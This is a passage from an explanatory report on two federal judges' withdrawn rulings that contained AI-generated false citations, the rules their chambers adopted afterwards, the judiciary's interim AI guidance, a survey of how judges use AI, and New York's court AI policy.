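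That advice is easier to follow for a company like CorMedix than for someone without a lawyer. Grassley made a similar point on the Senate floor. He said both cases involved "sophisticated parties" with the means to push back, and that if a poor litigant had received such a ruling, "the truth may never have come to light". The evidence for this is indirect, since nobody can count the errors that went unnoticed, but the CorMedix errors support it because finding them required reading the cited decisions.

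Errors by judges can also do more harm than errors by lawyers. Scott Schlegel, a state appeals judge in Louisiana, said in ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* that when a judge makes such a mistake, "it becomes the law". This slightly overstates the effect of the two rulings, because other courts do not have to follow a federal trial judge's opinion. But Wingate's order did bind the state from the day he issued it.

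### Did removing the rulings hide the errors?

Both judges cited the risk that someone might rely on a flawed ruling. They also argued that the docket showed what had happened and that the clerk's office would keep a copy, as its retention rules require. Neals added that nobody would use or keep the draft for any other purpose.

In the floor speech, Grassley called the lack of transparency "breathtaking" and said that both judges had removed their orders "without explanation". This was no longer accurate, because he had published their reasons four days earlier. It was closer to the truth in July. Neals had told the parties only that the opinion was "entered in error", and Wingate had declined to explain.

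An auditor can use a copy in the clerk's office, but an ordinary reader doesn't know to ask for it. The docket entries show when each ruling was removed but not what was wrong with it, so the judges' claim to have kept an accurate chronology is mostly fair, but their claim to transparency is much weaker. Neals also wrote that the quick withdrawal had avoided "any irreparable harm to litigants or counsel". This may be true in the strict legal sense, but lawyers in the Outlook Therapeutics case had already cited the opinion and had to withdraw the citation.

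Susan Tanner, a law professor at the University of Louisville, told The Washington Times in August that the judges owed the public a full account of what went wrong and why. The judges gave a partial account in their October letters, three months after the errors came to light and only after Senator Grassley had asked.

### Follow-up in 2026

Grassley had ended the floor speech by warning that Congress would step in if the judiciary did not fix the problem. Little follow-up is known. In January 2026 he discussed the rulings with the journalist Sharyl Attkisson, who reported in *(WATCH) Grassley* (2026) that he hoped the AO would "take disciplinary action and also set a standard". The AO can help with a standard, but the circuits' chief judges and councils are responsible for discipline.

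On June 25, 2026, Grassley wrote to Conrad again, this time with Senator Bill Hagerty. Grassley and Hagerty (2026) objected to a Pride Month event at the New Jersey district court, a chapter on climate science in a manual for judges, and the AO's collection of data on race and gender identity, but did not mention AI.

Political Wire's *Grassley Rushes Through Trump Judicial Nominees* (2026) reports that Democrats will take control of the Senate in January 2027, so Grassley's time as chair is nearly over. The next chair will decide whether the committee asks the judges anything more.

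## Rules for the use of AI in judges' chambers

Grassley called on the judiciary to adopt formal rules on AI. By then, Neals and Wingate had changed the rules in their own chambers in quite different ways.

Neals put his ban in writing. It forbids all law clerks and interns from using generative AI to research or draft opinions and orders. He described the ban as temporary, until the AO adopts "formal, universal policies and procedures". He also wrote that he had strengthened his chambers' review of draft opinions, but did not explain how.

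The ban's limits are not entirely clear. In a footnote, Neals distinguished drafting with generative AI from using "commonplace research tools" in which AI is built in and unavoidable. Legal databases such as Westlaw now offer a feature that writes an answer to a legal question. Read strictly, the footnote does not exempt that feature, because a clerk can search Westlaw without it, but a new intern could easily conclude that it does.

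Wingate now requires a second law clerk to independently review every draft opinion, order and memorandum decision before it reaches him. Staff also print every cited case from Westlaw and attach the copies to the final draft. He did not announce a ban on AI.

### Would the new rules have caught the errors?

The table below is the author's analysis, since neither judge has published a test of his new rules. It assumes that staff follow the rules and that AI produced the false content. It leaves out Neals's stricter review because he gave no details.

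| Error | Neals's written ban | Wingate's second clerk | Wingate's printed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation from a real case | Prevents it | Catches it if the clerk looks for the words | Help, but someone must still look for the words |
| Nonexistent case | Prevents it | Probably catches it | Catch it, because there is nothing to print |
| Misstated outcome of a real case | Prevents it | Catches it if the clerk reads the decision | Help, but someone must still read them |
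| Invented quotation from a statute | Prevents it | Catches it if the clerk opens the statute | No help |
| Wrong parties | Prevents it | Catches it if the clerk compares the draft with the docket | No help |
| Absent testimony | Prevents it | Catches it only if the clerk opens the case record | No help |
| Draft docketed too early | No help | No help if the draft skips this review too | Little help, though missing copies are a warning sign |

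The ban does well in the table only on the assumption that staff obey it. Neals's intern had already broken a spoken ban "without disclosure", as Neals put it. A written rule is harder to miss or forget, but someone who breaks it still has a reason to keep quiet, and if they do, the reviewer doesn't know which passages to distrust. The ban also does nothing about false citations that arrive in a lawyer's brief, as in *Lewis*.

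Wingate's practice of printing the cited cases would have helped more in Neals's chambers than in Wingate's own, where most of the errors concerned the parties, the statute and the evidence. Attaching the cited pages of the record and the statute as well would cover much of what the printed cases miss, with little extra work.

Both judges blamed the release of an unfinished draft, but neither announced a measure aimed at that mistake. Adding another review would not necessarily prevent it, because a draft could be released without that review too. A more direct remedy would be to require the judge to confirm that the exact version being docketed is final, but neither letter mentions such a step.

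### The interim guidance of July 2025

The federal judiciary was working on AI policy before either ruling. On April 7, almost three months before the CorMedix opinion, Bloomberg Law's *US Courts Cautiously Experiment With AI to Speed Up Their Work* (2025) mentioned an AI task force. The task force wrote interim guidance, which the AO sent to all federal courts on July 31, eight days after the two judges withdrew their rulings and just over two months before Grassley wrote to them.

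Grassley's questions therefore did not produce the guidance, but they brought it to public attention, because Conrad described it in the October 21 letter that accompanied the judges' replies. The withdrawals may have influenced the final text, but eight days left little time for that, and neither Conrad nor the judges have said they did.

According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), the guidance offers "general, non-technical suggestions" for judges, chambers staff and other employees. The right-hand column below lists what Conrad's summary leaves open.

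| Subject | Advice | Left to each court or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Core judicial functions | Avoid delegating decisions to AI, and take extreme care when using it on novel legal questions | Whether AI may draft parts of a ruling |
| Verification | Review and independently verify everything AI produces | Who checks, and against which sources |
| Accountability | The people who use AI, and those who approve its use, answer for the work | What happens when someone fails to check |
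| Disclosure | Consider whether to disclose the use of AI, and to whom | Whether to disclose it at all |
| Locally approved tools | Consider defining the tasks for which staff may use them | Which tools and which tasks |

The advice on verification is the most relevant to the two rulings, and anyone who followed it would have found the errors. But both judges already expected staff to check citations. The advice on disclosure might have helped more, at least within chambers. If the intern had told Neals or a law clerk about using ChatGPT, that person would have had a reason to check the cited cases. Conrad's summary does not cover what to do after an error, such as how to mark a corrected opinion.

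The judiciary has not published the guidance. A spokesperson declined to give FedScoop a copy for its article *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails*, and the courts also refused to give one to Bloomberg Government. As a result, it is hard for litigants to tell whether a judge is following the guidance.

Paul Drutz-Hannahs, who leads the judiciary's AI pilot, told FedScoop in May 2025 that the courts' decentralized structure is a strength, because one court can test something that others may then copy. That requires courts to know what the others are doing, and in October 2025 the task force was still considering a website where courts could share their rules and experiences.

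### National policy in 2026

In March 2026 the judiciary was still deciding whether to turn on the generative AI features in the legal research products it already buys. According to the Judicial Conference of the United States (2026), Conrad had put the question to the committee on court administration, which was consulting five other committees. The budget committee had discussed the long-term cost. The committee on judges' ethics reported that it had issued 23 private opinions in six months but did not say what they were about.

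Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight* reported that AI was also a main topic when the Judicial Conference met in September. Sidney Thomas, the federal appeals judge who chairs the task force, described its progress afterward. The task force has 24 members, has identified more than 60 issues and has made 30 recommendations, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. The July 2025 guidance is one of the 30 recommendations. The issues extend beyond judges' chambers and include information security, ethics training, probation and public defenders.

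Thomas's examples of successful AI use came from court administration. In the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, people without lawyers filed 49 percent of appeals in the previous year, often by hand, and AI turns their handwriting into readable text. The Ninth, Fifth and Sixth Circuits also use AI to check whether filings meet formal requirements. Jeffrey Sutton, the Sixth Circuit's chief judge, said the software lets staff tell people what to fix and does not reject appeals. A person can usually correct a mistake in this work before it affects the outcome, unlike an invented witness in a restraining order.

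Thomas expected more recommendations within a year, and these would then go to the Judicial Conference. As of December 2026, the judiciary does not appear to have announced a permanent policy for chambers, so Neals's temporary ban is probably still in force.

Proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers machine-generated evidence at trial, not how judges draft rulings. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) reported that the judiciary's advisers agreed to a long delay in May 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* later described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the effort.

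### How federal judges use AI

The best public evidence on what happens in chambers is a survey led by Northwestern University, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). The researchers drew a random sample of 502 from the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, keeping each type in proportion. They sent the questions in early December 2025, about six weeks after Grassley released the two judges' letters, and 112 judges (22.3 percent) replied.

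Of these, 61.6 percent had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4 percent used one daily or weekly. Westlaw's AI research features were the most common (38.4 percent), followed by ChatGPT (28.6 percent). Only three judges had used Perplexity. The main use was legal research, at 30 percent, and only two judges said they used AI to draft orders, opinions or other case documents.

The judges reported somewhat more AI use by their staff, including 39.8 percent for legal research. Actual use is probably higher. Some judges wrote that they didn't know what their staff did, and Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to miss AI use than to report use that didn't happen. Neals, for example, would presumably have answered in June 2025 that nobody in his chambers used generative AI.

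Of the judges asked, 33.3 percent said they permit their staff to use AI, and 20.4 percent said they formally prohibit it. Another 17.6 percent discourage it without a formal ban, and 24.1 percent have no official policy. Formal bans are more common, at 26.2 percent, among district judges, the group that includes Neals and Wingate.

Judges agree more than these labels suggest. One judge who "formally prohibited" AI lets clerks use it for research on Westlaw. Another, who "permitted and encouraged" it, has a firm rule against AI writing the content of orders, so the two chambers may have almost the same policy.

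Training in AI lags behind its use. About 61 percent of respondents said that court administrators had not offered any training or that they weren't sure whether any had been offered. Only 16.7 percent of the district judges had attended a session.

These results may not apply to all judges. For a sample this size, chance alone gives a margin of error of up to about nine percentage points. A bigger worry is that judges with strong views for or against AI may have been more likely to reply. Only six appeals judges took part, too few to draw conclusions about appeals courts. The answers also depend on what a judge counts as AI. Fifteen judges who had just reported using one of the listed tools then said they do not use AI in their work.

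### A ban or supervised use?

Neals is the best-known judge with a ban, but his letter is his only public argument for it. The fullest arguments come from anonymous judges in the survey. One let law clerks try CoCounsel, an AI tool from Westlaw's owner, but later prohibited AI for research and decisions because everyone in chambers agreed that the risks outweighed the benefits. Another described a law clerk who finished a memo and, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases it cited were fake. The judge did not know which tool the clerk had used, so the example better supports caution about unknown tools than about all AI tools.

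A ban also avoids a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Reading every source to verify an AI draft takes up much of the time AI saves, and skipping that check risks leaving errors in the ruling. Some judges add that clerks who rely on AI may lose skills they need.

Allison Goddard, the California magistrate judge, takes the opposite view. She told Bloomberg Government that the best approach is "to run towards technology, not away from it". She uses AI for routine tasks and even for first drafts of orders, and has written rules for her chambers that focus on protecting private information.

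Xavier Rodriguez, a district judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey, tested how much time AI could save. He recorded how long it took to write a 130-page ruling with findings of fact and conclusions of law in the usual way. After releasing it, he had an AI tool draft the findings of fact from public documents in the case. He estimates that with the AI draft, including the time to check it, the parties could have had an answer in two months instead of ten. But the estimate is based on one case, and Rodriguez already knew the record and the right answer when he judged the draft. Checking a draft in an unfamiliar case would probably take longer.

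The judge's staff may use AI under three rules. The judge must approve any new tool, and staff must run AI work through Microsoft Word's editing features and check its content in a legal database, either Westlaw or Lexis. The database check would catch errors about other courts' decisions, but not errors about the case's own record.

Other judges use AI for narrower tasks. Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, used an AI tool to research a question during a hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). In *Judges On AI*, Alan Albright, a district judge in Texas, writes about using AI to organize material for hearings and opinions. One judge told the ABA Journal that her chambers now use AI to check orders for hallucinated cases before issuing them. That may be the easiest use to defend, as long as nobody assumes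 that every case is real because the AI flagged none.

Much of the disagreement is about what staff will do when a judge isn't watching. David Kemp, who teaches generative AI at Rutgers Law School, called bans on intern use a "knee-jerk reaction" and would rather teach students when not to use AI. The New Jersey case gives his view some support, since the intern ignored both the judge's rule and the law school's, but allowing AI doesn't make people check their work either.

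As a compromise, many judges in the survey let staff research with AI but not write with it. But Neals says the intern used ChatGPT for research, which this rule would permit. The compromise is safer when judges limit staff to Westlaw or Lexis, as several do, because those tools draw on real cases. Jaitley and colleagues note that other errors, such as a wrong summary of what a court held, are harder to remove. Three of the CorMedix errors were of that kind.

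### New York's binding policy

New York's state courts adopted firmer rules in an interim policy that took effect in October 2025, the month Grassley released the two federal judges' letters. The policy binds every judge and employee of the state court system. It covers anything they do on a court device and any court work they do on other devices, such as a personal laptop.

The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) sets out the main requirements. Judges and staff may use only generative AI programs that the courts' technology division has approved, and they must thoroughly review the output for accuracy and bias. All judges, and all employees with computer access, must take initial and periodic training. Individual judges can still forbid an approved tool for a particular task, so a New York judge could adopt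 a ban close to Neals's.

Unlike the federal guidance, the policy is public. It also uses "must" in some places where the federal guidance uses "consider", most clearly on the choice of tools. A federal equivalent would probably have to come from the Judicial Conference, since the AO's guidance is only advisory.

New York's rules might not have been enough to prevent the two federal failures. The first list of approved programs included ChatGPT, though only its free version, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff*. The policy warns that general-purpose programs are unsuitable for legal research and writing, but an intern might take ChatGPT's approval to mean the opposite, and the required training would have to correct that. Neither the committee nor Bloomberg Government names Perplexity among the approved products, so Wingate's clerk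 would probably have broken the policy by using it at all.

The committee may drop ChatGPT from the list. More than 200 judges and employees have tested Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which does not learn from what users type, and the committee expects that this tool could meet all of the courts' needs for generative AI. Using only Copilot Chat would better protect confidential information, but it can also invent quotations.
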